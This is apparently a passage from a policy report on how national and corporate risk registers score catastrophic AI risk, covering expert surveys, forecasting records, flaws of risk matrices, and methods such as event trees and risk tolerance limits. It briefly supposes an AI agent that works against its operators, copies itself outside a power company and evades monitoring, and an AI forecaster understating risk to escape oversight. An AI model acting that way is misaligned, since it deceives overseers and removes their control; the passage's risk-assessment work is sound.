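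The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. The interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for dangerous capabilities shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts agreed. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe is, especially for risks without historical precedents. An average of 21.5 percent could mean that everyone said roughly that, or that four-fifths of the experts said 5 percent and the rest said 87.5 percent. The right policy might be the same in both cases, but in the second the average describes almost nobody's opinion.

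The 24 probabilities can't be added up because the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", while "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" describe causes of a catastrophe more than kinds of one. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent, but 10 percent if they all described the same event. The researchers did not ask about the combined probability, and they warn against inferring it from the separate ones.

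Wording matters at least as much. In earlier forecasting tournaments, where a catastrophe could mean 800 million deaths instead of one million, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent. Those estimates would score 1 or 2 for likelihood on the British scale, rather than 4. The definition probably explains much of the gap, but it may not explain all of it because the forecasters were also different. The researchers raised the study's own threshold for financial losses from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test showed that some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage in a year. They did not change the level below, so a loss of $50 billion now fits neither level.

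Even specialists in forecasting can misread answers to an unusual question. According to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report on another expert survey after a commenter found an error. The error concerned a question that asked people to predict other people's judgments rather than give their own.

The drop in probability between the two scenarios in the Delphi study is probably more reliable than either probability alone. The same people answered both questions, and someone who exaggerates the danger in one is likely to exaggerate it in the other. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks when the experts assumed some mitigation, but the instructions didn't specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

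### The record of AI forecasts

Nobody can yet check the five-year estimates of harm, but many forecasts of AI's abilities have reached their target dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

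Some of the errors were very large. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had also joined *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public, and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but AI had reached 94 percent by September.

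Other groups did better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The one large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters here because cyberattack is where AI most clearly enters the scored part of the British register. In an older survey, taken about six years before ChatGPT, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judges their timing about right overall. Forecasters therefore don't always underestimate AI progress, but most of them did in the period that matters for today's registers.

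### Why faster progress need not mean more harm

Experts who underestimated how soon capabilities would arrive have not necessarily underestimated the harm, because capability is only one of the conditions for a catastrophe. Suppose that in 2025 an expert saw a 50 percent chance of a dangerous capability arriving by 2030, and a 20 percent chance that it would then cause a catastrophe before the period ended. The overall chance of catastrophe would be 10 percent. If the capability arrives in 2026, that chance doubles to 20 percent, provided the second estimate stays the same. That estimate could rise because there is more time for something to go wrong, or fall because the same models help defenders and governments tend to react to a danger they can see.

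Todd notes that most forecasters badly underestimated what AI would be able to do, but were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Economic effects depend on companies changing how they work, which takes longer than training a model. Some catastrophes might come without this delay, since an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out.

AI experts usually give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. If superforecasters gave low numbers partly because they expected slow progress, the experts' better record on capabilities is a reason to raise them. But that record doesn't show that the experts understand wars, epidemics or how institutions respond to a crisis, which superforecasters have more practice forecasting. The same applies to the World Economic Forum's survey, where AI came 30th. Respondents who ranked AI low because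 they thought it was distant should probably move it up, but those who had counted it under misinformation or war don't have that reason to change their ranking.

Estimates of harm are also much harder to score than benchmark forecasts, which can turn out to be wrong within weeks. If the 21 percent chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks were correct and spread evenly over the five years, there would still be a 94 percent chance of none in the first fifteen months. An expert who put the five-year risk at 1 percent would have expected almost the same, so fifteen months without a catastrophe are very weak evidence about who is right.

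AI systems may soon do part of this work. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Officials could use one to estimate the probability of every scenario in a register at little cost and update the estimates each week. But nobody knows how well this skill carries over to less traditional questions, including conditional ones such as how a new safeguard would change the chance of an accident. Loss of control poses an extra difficulty, because a system trying to escape oversight would have a reason to give a low estimate.

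## Whether likelihood-impact scoring understates catastrophic AI outcomes

A risk matrix can give an event that kills 2,000 people the same impact score as one that kills 10 million, so it understates the impact of the largest AI outcomes, however likely they are. It also has no axis to show whether a loss is permanent. A short time horizon and the choice of scenario can also understate AI risk, but how much depends on whether the danger will grow and how likely the worst cases are, and experts dispute both. Most of these criticisms use expected loss as the standard, which has its own problems and may be wrong for people who plan for emergencies.

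### An impact scale without a top

Suppose one AI accident has a 10 percent chance of happening within five years and would kill 2,000 people in Britain, while a larger one has a 0.1 percent chance and would kill 10 million. The expected deaths are 0.1 × 2,000 = 200 for the smaller accident and 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 for the larger, fifty times as many. On the British grid, both get the top impact score, which covers everything above 1,000 deaths, but the larger accident is three likelihood levels lower, so anyone reading the grid would put the smaller one first.

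Officials designed the likelihood scale for rare events, with three of its five levels below 5 percent, but they did not extend the impact scale in the same way. Its lower levels end at 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 deaths, each about five times the one before. If the scale continued in these steps, 10 million deaths would score 10, and the death of all 69 million people in Britain would score 11.

Each likelihood level is also about five times the one below it, as the UK government explained in 2023, so adding the two scores roughly ranks risks by expected deaths. On the published scale, the smaller accident scores 4 + 5 = 9 and the larger one 1 + 5 = 6. On the extended scale, the larger accident scores 1 + 10 = 11 and ranks first.

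The lowest likelihood band, by contrast, can make a negligible risk look larger than it is, because "under 0.2 percent" covers both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in a billion chance. The two accidents would have equal expected deaths if the larger accident's chance were 1 in 50,000, and the grid would rank them correctly if that chance were any lower. The impact score is too low whatever the likelihood, but the ranking is wrong only if the catastrophe is likely enough. Most published estimates for AI are well above 1 in 50,000, and even the lowest figure from the forecasting tournaments, 0.01 percent by 2030, is five times that.

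Pandemics have the same problem. Boyd and Wilson point out that only two of the nine European countries in the CSS comparison, Switzerland and the Netherlands, had top impact categories that roughly matched Covid-19, and even there a worse pandemic would fall in the same category. Assessors may also hesitate to use the top category. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, cites research showing that people avoid the ends of a scale, and suggests that it can make sense to add a more extreme level to counter this.

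### When a longer horizon changes the order

As the river flood example showed, a risk with a constant yearly chance can score much higher over thirty years than over five. But a longer horizon raises the chance of every other risk too. If yearly chances stay constant, a risk that is more likely than another in one year is also more likely over any number of years, so the horizon can change the order only if some of those chances rise or fall.

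The table compares a flood with two versions of an AI accident, all with invented numbers.

| Yearly chance | Within 5 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Flood: 1% throughout | 4.9% | 14.0% |
| AI accident: 0.2% for five years, then 2% | 1.0% | 19.1% |
| AI accident: 2% for five years, then 0.2% | 9.6% | 11.4% |

If the AI risk rises, a five-year register makes it look about a fifth as likely as the flood, although the AI risk overtakes the flood after about nine years. If the AI risk falls, the five-year register puts it above the flood, but a fifteen-year register would put it below. The risk could fall if safeguards improve faster than the dangers grow. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* models the yearly risk of nuclear war this way and finds that it appears to have dropped substantially since the Cold War, although the record is too short to infer much about its current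 level.

AI's capabilities are improving quickly, so it is more plausible that the risk is rising than falling. But the yearly chance of a catastrophe, which nobody has measured, also depends on safeguards and on how people use the systems.

Short horizons are common outside Britain too. *A rapid review of best practices in the development of risk registers*, which covers public health emergencies, found that five years was the usual horizon, though some work used or suggested 10 to 25 years.

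Regular updates partly make up for a short horizon. In the rising case, officials who scored the AI accident again after one year would find a 2.8 percent chance over the next five years, and after two years, 4.5 percent. The likelihood score would rise from 2 to 3 four years before the more dangerous period began. Four years is enough time to buy generators but perhaps not to negotiate a treaty. Updates also help only if officials foresee the increase. If they assume that the next five years will be like the last five, the score will stay at 2 until the danger has already grown.

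### The tail that never gets a score

British officials exclude highly unlikely extremes before they score a risk. This matters more when a larger share of the expected harm lies in those extremes, the tail of the distribution. The numbers in this table are again invented.

| Version | Flood: chance × deaths | Expected deaths | AI failure: chance × deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
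| Mild | 10% × 10 | 1 | 10% × 100 | 10 |
| Reasonable worst case | 2% × 500 | 10 | 1% × 5,000 | 50 |
| Excluded extreme | 0.1% × 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% × 10 million | 10,000 |

Leaving out the extreme case removes 21 percent of the expected deaths from the flood and more than 99 percent of those from the AI failure. This never makes a risk look worse, but it may make little difference. If the extreme AI failure had a 1 in 100 million chance of happening, for example, it would add only 0.1 expected deaths.

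Recent disasters suggest that rare, extreme events can cause most of the harm. According to Boyd and Wilson, Covid-19 accounts for 95 percent of this century's disaster deaths, even counting only the official toll. It had already exceeded the worst pandemic scenario in most national risk assessments. Assessors can estimate such extremes from the long history of pandemics, but they have no past AI catastrophes to use.

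In the mid-2010s, a hazard needed at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring within five years to enter Britain's national assessment, according to guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. An event exactly at that cut-off that would kill 10 million people has 500 expected deaths, more than twice as many as the smaller AI accident above. If it were slightly less likely, it would not have qualified. Deliberate threats needed "credible intelligence" that someone had both the intent and the capability to carry them out. Intelligence services can look for such evidence about a terrorist group, but none could supply it about an AI model that nobody has built yet.

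Officials also asked whether a proposed scenario had consequences that existing entries did not cover. A permanent loss of control over AI would probably have met this test, but an AI-assisted attack on the power grid probably would not. Officials did not score combinations of risks, so if an AI agent disabled power stations, hospitals and phone networks, the assessment might have had an entry for each failure but no score for all three together.

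Under the same guidance, each risk also came with a short description of an "upper range", a rarer and more harmful version than the one officials scored. This description was in the full entry but not on the matrix, so a minister who looked only at the matrix would not know about it.

### Losses that last

British scorers consider the duration of harm as well as its scope and scale, so a long-lasting loss can score higher than a brief one. Suppose an AI failure costs the economy £500 million a year, and economists discount future losses by 3 percent a year. If the damage lasts one year, it falls in the "hundreds of millions" band and scores 3. If it lasts five years, the loss totals about £2.3 billion and scores 4. If it lasts forever, the loss totals £500 million ÷ 0.03, or about £16.7 billion, and scores 5.

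Scoring a loss's duration partly accounts for irreversibility, but only until the score reaches the top of the scale. A loss of £50 billion for one year and a loss of £50 billion every year forever would both get the top score of 5. The permanent loss is about 33 times as large at a 3 percent discount rate and 100 times as large at 1 percent, and the choice of rate is partly a judgment about how much future people matter.

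Recovery time is also a poor measure of permanent losses. Officials could write "more than ten years" for both a ruined harbor, which engineers can eventually rebuild, and an AI takeover that is never reversed. A takeover might leave people fed and housed but unable to change anything about how they lived. Estimates of yearly costs would omit most of that loss.

Economists sometimes distinguish permanent catastrophes from others. *Accounting for Timing when Assessing Health-Related Policies* reserves the term "truly catastrophic" for events that would leave nobody to benefit from a policy, and treats disasters with some chance of recovery separately. But it makes this distinction to choose a discount rate, and concludes that the probability of a true catastrophe is small enough that analysts could reasonably leave it out of that rate. The calculation treats the possible end of society as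 a reason to value future benefits slightly less, but does not count preventing it as a benefit.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Where the impact scale stops distinguishing | Horizon | Extreme outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| British register | above 1,000 deaths | 2 or 5 years | excluded before scoring |
| Dutch risk analysis | above 10,000 deaths | 5 years | some listed as unscored "wild cards" |
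| RAND's assessment for the US government | at billions of deaths | 30 years | included |
| The bank's register | at the loss of all its capital | 1 year | no common rule |
| EU capital rule for insurers | no fixed limit | 1 year | no effect beyond the one-in-200-year loss |
| Anthropic's misalignment rating | no numerical scale | none stated | included in words |

None of these methods has a separate axis for permanence. That omission and the open-ended top impact band can lower the assessed impact of an irreversible catastrophe but not raise it, whatever anyone believes about AI. They matter much less for an AI-assisted cyber attack on one water company, where the harm fits within the scale and people recover.

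Excluding extreme outcomes can also only lower a risk's score, but it lowers it much only if those outcomes are reasonably likely. A short horizon can make AI look less dangerous than other risks if its yearly risk is rising, or more dangerous if it is falling. RAND's assessment largely avoids both problems but still produced no probability for AI, so better rules about what to include do not guarantee a usable score.

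### Boyd and Wilson's six risks

In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk* (2022, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2023), Boyd and Wilson tested how much assumptions and decision rules can change a ranking of risks. They first ranked six hypothetical risks, which differed in probability and consequences, by expected deaths. They then varied the scenario (challenging or worst case), the time horizon (one year or fifty), the discount rate (zero or 3 percent), and the decision rule that turns the estimates into a ranking.

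The order of the risks changed in seven of the eight analyses. The discount rate alone can have a large effect, since a death fifty years from now counts as a full death at zero percent but as 0.23 of a death at 3 percent. When Boyd and Wilson plotted the six risks by likelihood and impact, two in the high-priority corner differed twentyfold in expected deaths.

The six risks are hypothetical, so the result shows that a ranking can depend heavily on assumptions readers never see, but it does not show how often the ranking in a real register would change. Risks that are far apart would keep their order under almost any assumptions.

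Boyd and Wilson also argue that several existential risks have a higher expected loss than any risk commonly found in national assessments, even over one year and counting only people alive today. If so, the case for including these risks in a national register does not depend on valuing distant generations.

As a rough calculation, suppose a pandemic that would kill 100,000 people in Britain has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, which gives 2,000 expected deaths a year. Human extinction would kill about 69 million people in Britain, so it would account for more expected deaths than the pandemic if its yearly chance were above 1 in 34,500. Some AI researchers put the chance far higher than that, while people who think AI could never acquire the necessary abilities put it at practically zero. The claim is therefore plausible but depends on disputed probabilities.

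Boyd and Wilson accept that these probabilities are very uncertain but reply that registers already contain uncertain numbers. The Swiss assessment put the yearly chance of a severe solar storm at 1 in 80 in 2015 and, after a new mathematical analysis, at 1 in 1,700 in 2020. Over five years, these chances come to 6.1 and 0.3 percent, or levels 4 and 2 on the British scale. Later evidence from tree rings suggests that large storms may be more common. Boyd and Wilson's point is a fair reply to anyone who would exclude AI merely because its probability is uncertain. But scientists can correct their estimates for solar storms by counting the traces of past ones, and loss of control over AI has left no such record.

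### What Cox proved about risk matrices

The risk analyst Tony Cox (2008) analyzed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

Cox also worked out how to color a matrix to minimize such errors, assuming that risk equals probability times impact. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions this requires. Every risk in a red cell (top priority) must be larger than every risk in a green cell (lowest priority). A small rise in probability and impact must not take a risk straight from green to red. Equal risks must have the same color as far as possible.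 If a matrix meets these conditions, every cell in the lowest likelihood row must be green, even where the impact is highest, and no cell in the row above can be red.

For example, suppose probability and impact each run from 0 to 1, in five equal bands. A risk with a probability of 0.01 and an impact of 0.9 is in the lowest likelihood band and the highest impact band. Its size, probability times impact, is 0.009. A risk with a probability and an impact of 0.15 is in the lowest band for both, but its size is 0.0225. If the severe risk were red and the mild one green, the matrix would rank the smaller risk higher. A designer who wants consistent colors therefore has to mark every event in the lowest likelihood band, including extinction, as low priority.

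The theorem assumes that impact has a maximum. If a grid's top impact band has no upper limit, the cell for very unlikely catastrophes can contain both a negligible risk and the largest risk, so no color would suit both. Companies that multiply likelihood and impact scores have a similar problem. At the bank that sends risks above 8 to its board, the smaller AI accident would score 4 × 5 = 20, but the larger would score only 1 × 5 = 5 and would not be sent to the board. Krisper objects in principle to multiplying the scores, because they are labels for categories, not quantities.

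### Errors in the other direction

Matrices can also overstate rare, severe risks. Krisper retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. The other spills 10 pounds once a week. An American military standard would arguably rate the frequent leak "medium" and the weekly one "high", although the weekly leak loses less than a fifth as much fuel.

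Cox's most cited criticism is that a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning worse than ranking risks at random, when severe events are rarer than mild ones. Suppose frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 is rated "medium" because its severity is high. A risk with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is rated "low" because neither is high. But multiplying frequency by severity gives 0.035 for the first risk and 0.14 for the second, so the matrix ranks the severe risk too high. Disasters usually become rarer as they get larger, so this result undermines the idea that matrices always neglect catastrophes.

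In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested Cox's criticism on twelve infections that patients in Canada could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were indeed much rarer. Risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000, but the matrix correctly ranked the observed "medium" risks above the "low" ones. The researchers could produce a ranking error only by adding data points generated from a fitted curve. They concluded that matrices should continue to inform decisions but not drive them.

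That is good evidence that matrices can work tolerably well for familiar risks, but weaker evidence about catastrophes, because blood services had already reduced the worst dangers and the data contained no high risks. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* reports that some animal disease specialists worry about the opposite error, arguing that using only a few categories can lead to a general overestimate of risk.

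People can also misread risk matrices. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, showed 2,699 people hypothetical flood risks, using the British likelihood bands. The matrices were not always better than a short written description. People understood a matrix better when its labels rose in proportion to the risk (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when they ran from 1 to 5. If each step on a 1-to-5 scale represents a roughly fivefold change, someone who sees an AI risk move from 5 to 4 may think it has fallen by a fifth, when it has fallen by about four-fifths.

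The research on risk matrices gives good reason to distrust rankings of risks with similar scores, but it does not show that every matrix ranks catastrophes too low. The main argument that the British grid underrates AI catastrophes is that its top impact band has no upper limit.

### Expected loss and tiny probabilities

An estimate of expected loss can depend almost entirely on how much is at stake. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that extinction would eliminate 10¹⁶ years of life, nearly all of them belonging to people not yet born. It then estimates the cost of saving one year of life if $250 billion reduced the risk of extinction by 1 percent. The estimates range from about 12 cents to $1,600, depending on the original probability of extinction. Preventing disasters that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million per year of life saved.

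The comparison changes if only people alive today count. Eight billion people with 50 years left each have 4 × 10¹¹ years of life between them, so every figure for extinction becomes 25,000 times higher, giving a range of about $3,000 to $39 million. Depending on the probability, preventing extinction might still be a bargain or might be far worse value than preparing for ordinary disasters.

Critics of expected loss object most strongly to how it treats tiny probabilities. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing 10¹⁶ years of life is an expected loss of 10,000 years. An imagined catastrophe could therefore outrank a real flood if it were large enough, and no evidence could show whether its chance was one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion. Philosophers call the willingness to follow this reasoning fanaticism.

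One way to avoid the problem is to count only the people a government now serves. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all 69 million people in Britain is an expected loss of 0.00007 deaths, too few to plan for. Another is to ignore probabilities below a cut-off, as British officials once did with hazards below 1 in 20,000. But which risks fall below the cut-off depends on how officials divide them up. If ten separate routes to an AI catastrophe each had a chance of 1 in 30,000, officials would ignore all ten, although the combined chance would be about 1 in 3,000.

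The objection to relying on tiny probabilities is weaker for AI than for more exotic dangers, since many experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at several percent or some fraction of a percent. A flood planner would take those probabilities seriously. But if skeptics are right that loss of control is practically impossible, a large expected loss would depend on the kind of tiny probability that critics distrust.

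Expected loss also depends on value judgments. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp ask how researchers can keep their own assumptions out of analyses that may affect people with different values, and how to compare risks with different amounts of evidence. Officials have no standard method to adopt. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of existential hazard and found no single best way to estimate these likelihoods.

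### What emergency planners need from a score

A stronger defense of the registers than the difficulty of the numbers is that emergency planners need to know where preparation would help most, which may not be where the expected loss is highest. In the two invented AI accidents, suppose better preparation would save 1,000 of the 2,000 people in the smaller one but only 5,000 of the 10 million in the larger one, because there are only so many ambulances and hospital beds.

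| | Smaller accident | Larger accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within five years | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths | 200 | 10,000 |
| Expected lives saved by better preparation | 100 | 5 |
| Expected lives saved by halving the chance | 100 | 5,000 |

The British grid ranks the two accidents in the right order for preparation. Its open-ended top impact band is a sensible simplification for that purpose, because beyond some point every disaster exceeds what the emergency services can handle. Adding higher bands would make the larger accident look more important without giving an ambulance service anything more to do about it.

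An invented probability could also do harm. Suppose a department gave loss of control a likelihood score of 1, meaning under 0.2 percent, because nobody could defend a higher number. Ministers and companies might read this as an official finding that the danger was remote. If the real chance were 5 percent, it would have been better to leave the risk unscored. The register shows uncertainty with lines around each plotted point, but for loss of control these might stretch across the whole grid and be of no use to planners.

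In a separate process for AI, like the ones the British government already runs, analysts who follow AI full time can watch capabilities, safeguards and incidents without having to estimate a five-year probability. The UK Government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025) does include some rare catastrophes, though. It gives a civil nuclear accident the highest impact score and a lower likelihood than a pandemic.

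However, a separate list makes it harder to compare AI with other risks, and that comparison is still needed to divide money and staff between them. The problem is also wider than AI. Hilton told Parliament in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the British assessment did not sufficiently explore low-probability, high-impact risks or risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. That conclusion drew on twelve interviews with civil servants and an analysis of the country's preparations for Covid-19.

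The defense also applies only to emergency response. If a safety measure halved the chance of either accident, it would save 100 expected lives in the smaller one and 5,000 in the larger. A finance minister who used the emergency planners' grid to divide a prevention budget would therefore misallocate the money. The American infrastructure register is meant to guide the federal budget as well as preparation, so it would need separate estimates of the benefits of prevention.

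## Methods proposed to replace or supplement the matrix

Researchers have proposed several methods for AI risks that a risk matrix handles badly. Analysts can estimate a risk step by step, regulators can set a limit on how much risk is acceptable, officials can look for policies that work in many possible futures, and planners can prepare for a failure without knowing how likely it is. Step-by-step estimates and preparedness plans fit into an existing register, while limits and policy comparisons mostly need a separate process. There is hardly any evidence yet that any of these methods leads to better decisions about AI.

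The proposed methods are easier to compare when applied to the same loss-of-control scenario, in which a British electricity company uses an AI agent to balance supply and demand. The agent starts working against its operators, copies itself to computers outside the company and cuts off power to several cities for two weeks. Two thousand people die, which would give the scenario the top impact score in the British register.

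### Estimating the risk step by step

Nuclear and aviation engineers use two kinds of diagram for accidents like this. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backward to its causes. For example, the agent could reach the network's controls because the company gave it access or because it stole a password. If these causes were independent and had chances of 20 and 10 percent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28 percent. An event tree runs forward from a first event and branches wherever a safeguard could hold or fail.

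The table follows one path through an event tree, from a model's capability to the resulting deaths. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and the ranges are invented.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A model capable of this exists within five years | 20% | 90% |
| It tends to act against its operators | 1% | 30% |
| It has access to the network's controls | 10% | 60% |
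| Monitoring and safeguards fail to stop it | 5% | 50% |
| Engineers cannot restore power by hand within days | 10% | 50% |
| All five | 0.0001% | 4% |

The widest of the five ranges covers a factor of 30, but their product covers a factor of about 40,000. The five chances are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest, so analysts run a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the five values and repeats this thousands of times. If each value is equally likely to fall in any doubling within its range, 90 percent of the results fall between about 0.002 and 0.2 percent, and the average result is 0.05 percent. This is still a hundredfold range, but nearly all of it lies in the lowest British likelihood band.

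The simulation treats the five estimates as independent, which they probably aren't. A model that is good at hiding its intentions would also be good at getting past monitoring, and an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about all of them. If the five values always rose and fell together, the range would run from 0.0002 to 2.4 percent and the average would be 0.4 percent, seven times the simulation's average. Analysts can represent such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which several steps can share a cause and new evidence about one step changes the estimates for others.

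The tree is useful even to someone who distrusts the final number. The model's tendency to act against its operators accounts for nearly half of the spread in the simulation's results, so research on that step would narrow the estimate most. If the company trained enough engineers to cut the last chance to a fifth of its current value, the total risk would also fall to a fifth, whatever the other four chances were.

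### The first attempts for AI

In 2025 several groups adapted these tools to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends building scenarios and estimating probabilities together, because capability tests measure a source of risk but not the harm. For loss of control, it sketches a "bow-tie" diagram, which joins a fault tree and an event tree at the moment people lose control of an agent. The left side shows causes and preventive measures, such as limits on computing power, and the right side shows consequences and responses, such as an international shutdown protocol.

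*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step procedure for estimating AI risk. Analysts choose scenarios, break them into steps, estimate the risk without AI, pick tests that indicate what a model can do, ask experts how a model with a given test score would change each step, and combine the answers by simulation. The result is a statement such as "there is an X percent chance of more than Y dollars in damage a year", which a regulator can compare with a limit.

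A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyber attack. Nine of the 43 security experts invited agreed to estimate the numbers for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from an AI model playing five different experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected yearly loss.

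The human experts and the AI model disagreed widely on the one scenario they both estimated. They gave similar probabilities for each step of the attack, but the AI model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The experts' estimate of how much AI multiplied the total risk could be more than ten times as high as the model's. Uncertainty grew in almost every scenario as the assumed AI became more capable. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. AI models have since broken into a hardened test network, so the more capable AI in the scenarios is probably a better guide to today's risk than the AI the researchers called current.

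*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), proposes a method that requires less precision. Assessors examine a model's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting to find possible routes to harm. They then rate the likelihood and severity of each route in bands that span about a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A spreadsheet tool combines the entries into a report card. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the method keeps a matrix but gives it ten levels, the highest of which is a global catastrophe. This extends the impact scale, which is the change the British version most needs.

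These methods come from industries where engineers can divide a system into parts with known failure rates, such as the pumps and valves of a power station. They are weaker for AI because nobody can divide an AI model in this way. Wisakanto and colleagues compare analyzing one to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. *Dark Speculation*, a 2025 paper on frontier AI, argues that nobody can list all the relevant events, let alone assign them probabilities. It proposes alternating between imagining new catastrophes and estimating their losses and probabilities. This should reduce the number of missing events but cannot show that none remain.

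Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when a few rare disasters cause most of the harm, and suggest modeling those disasters separately. They don't claim that it works for slow, diffuse harms, so gradual loss of control would need another method. Bates similarly warns that the results of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an earlier essay on uncertain AI forecasts, hold only under specific assumptions about how the steps fit together. Using ranges instead of single numbers also doesn't correct a tree that is missing a branch.

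*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction through AI is too unlike anything in the past for anyone to estimate its odds from experience, and that no theory exists from which to deduce them. This objection is strong against a single figure for extinction but weaker for the electricity scenario, because anyone with access to the company can find out today what its agent has permission to do and how long a manual restart takes. An event tree separates steps that can be checked in this way from those that are still guesswork. It also shows experts where they disagree, which a rating of "low" or "catastrophic" does not.

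### Limits on tolerable risk

The electricity company needs a limit on acceptable risk, as well as a probability, to decide whether it may use the agent. For dams and chemical plants, authorities compare the estimated risk with a line on an F–N curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least a given number of people (N). The table compares the limit that the US Army Corps of Engineers applies to a dam with the Dutch guideline for a chemical plant.

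| Deaths | American limit for one dam, per year | Dutch guideline for one plant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

On the American line, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times as rare, so frequency times deaths stays constant. The Dutch line requires it to be a hundred times as rare, which gives large disasters extra weight. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes expressing the tolerable risk from AI as probability times severity, which would follow the American slope. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) mentions F–N diagrams as one possible format and notes that the choice of criterion may reflect an ethical viewpoint.

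The simulated average for the electricity scenario, 0.05 percent over five years, is about 1 in 9,300 a year. If the American line were extended to 2,000 deaths, it would set a limit of 1 in 2 million a year, and the simulated average would be about 200 times that limit. Even the low end of the simulated range, roughly 1 in 250,000 a year, would be over the limit, so a hundredfold uncertainty needn't prevent a decision.

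But the American limit applies to a single dam. A country with 1,000 dams, each exactly at the limit, would accept an accident with 2,000 deaths about once in 2,000 years, and the AI scenario is well below that. The result therefore depends on whether the limit applies to one model, one developer or the whole country, none of which is a clear equivalent of a dam.

It also depends on whose risk the limit applies to. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) distinguishes individual risk, one person's chance of dying in a year, from societal risk, the chance of an event with many deaths. If the 2,000 deaths could fall on anyone in Britain, each person's yearly risk from the scenario would be about 1 in 320 million. Hardly anyone would worry about a risk that small, so the scenario would exceed only a limit on societal risk.

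No such limit exists for AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* found in February 2025 that no developer had set one explicitly, and argues that regulators should set one through a democratic process. Developers' capability thresholds imply some tolerance, but outsiders can't tell from the thresholds what it is. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticized one developer for leaving its tolerance unclear and asked it to state the largest probability and severity of harm it would accept. *Safety Co-Option* warns that without an agreed tolerance, companies and governments can use an AI arms race to justify weaker safety standards.

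Even with an agreed limit, a developer could not currently prove that its model's risk stays below 1 in 2 million a year. Nuclear regulators face a milder version of this problem. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), American reactor designers have to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, and the risk of death from reactor accidents has to stay below 0.1 percent of certain other risks Americans face. Designers can support such claims with tests of individual parts. *Affirmative safety* proposes requiring AI developers to provide positive evidence of safety too, so a lack of evidence would count against the model.

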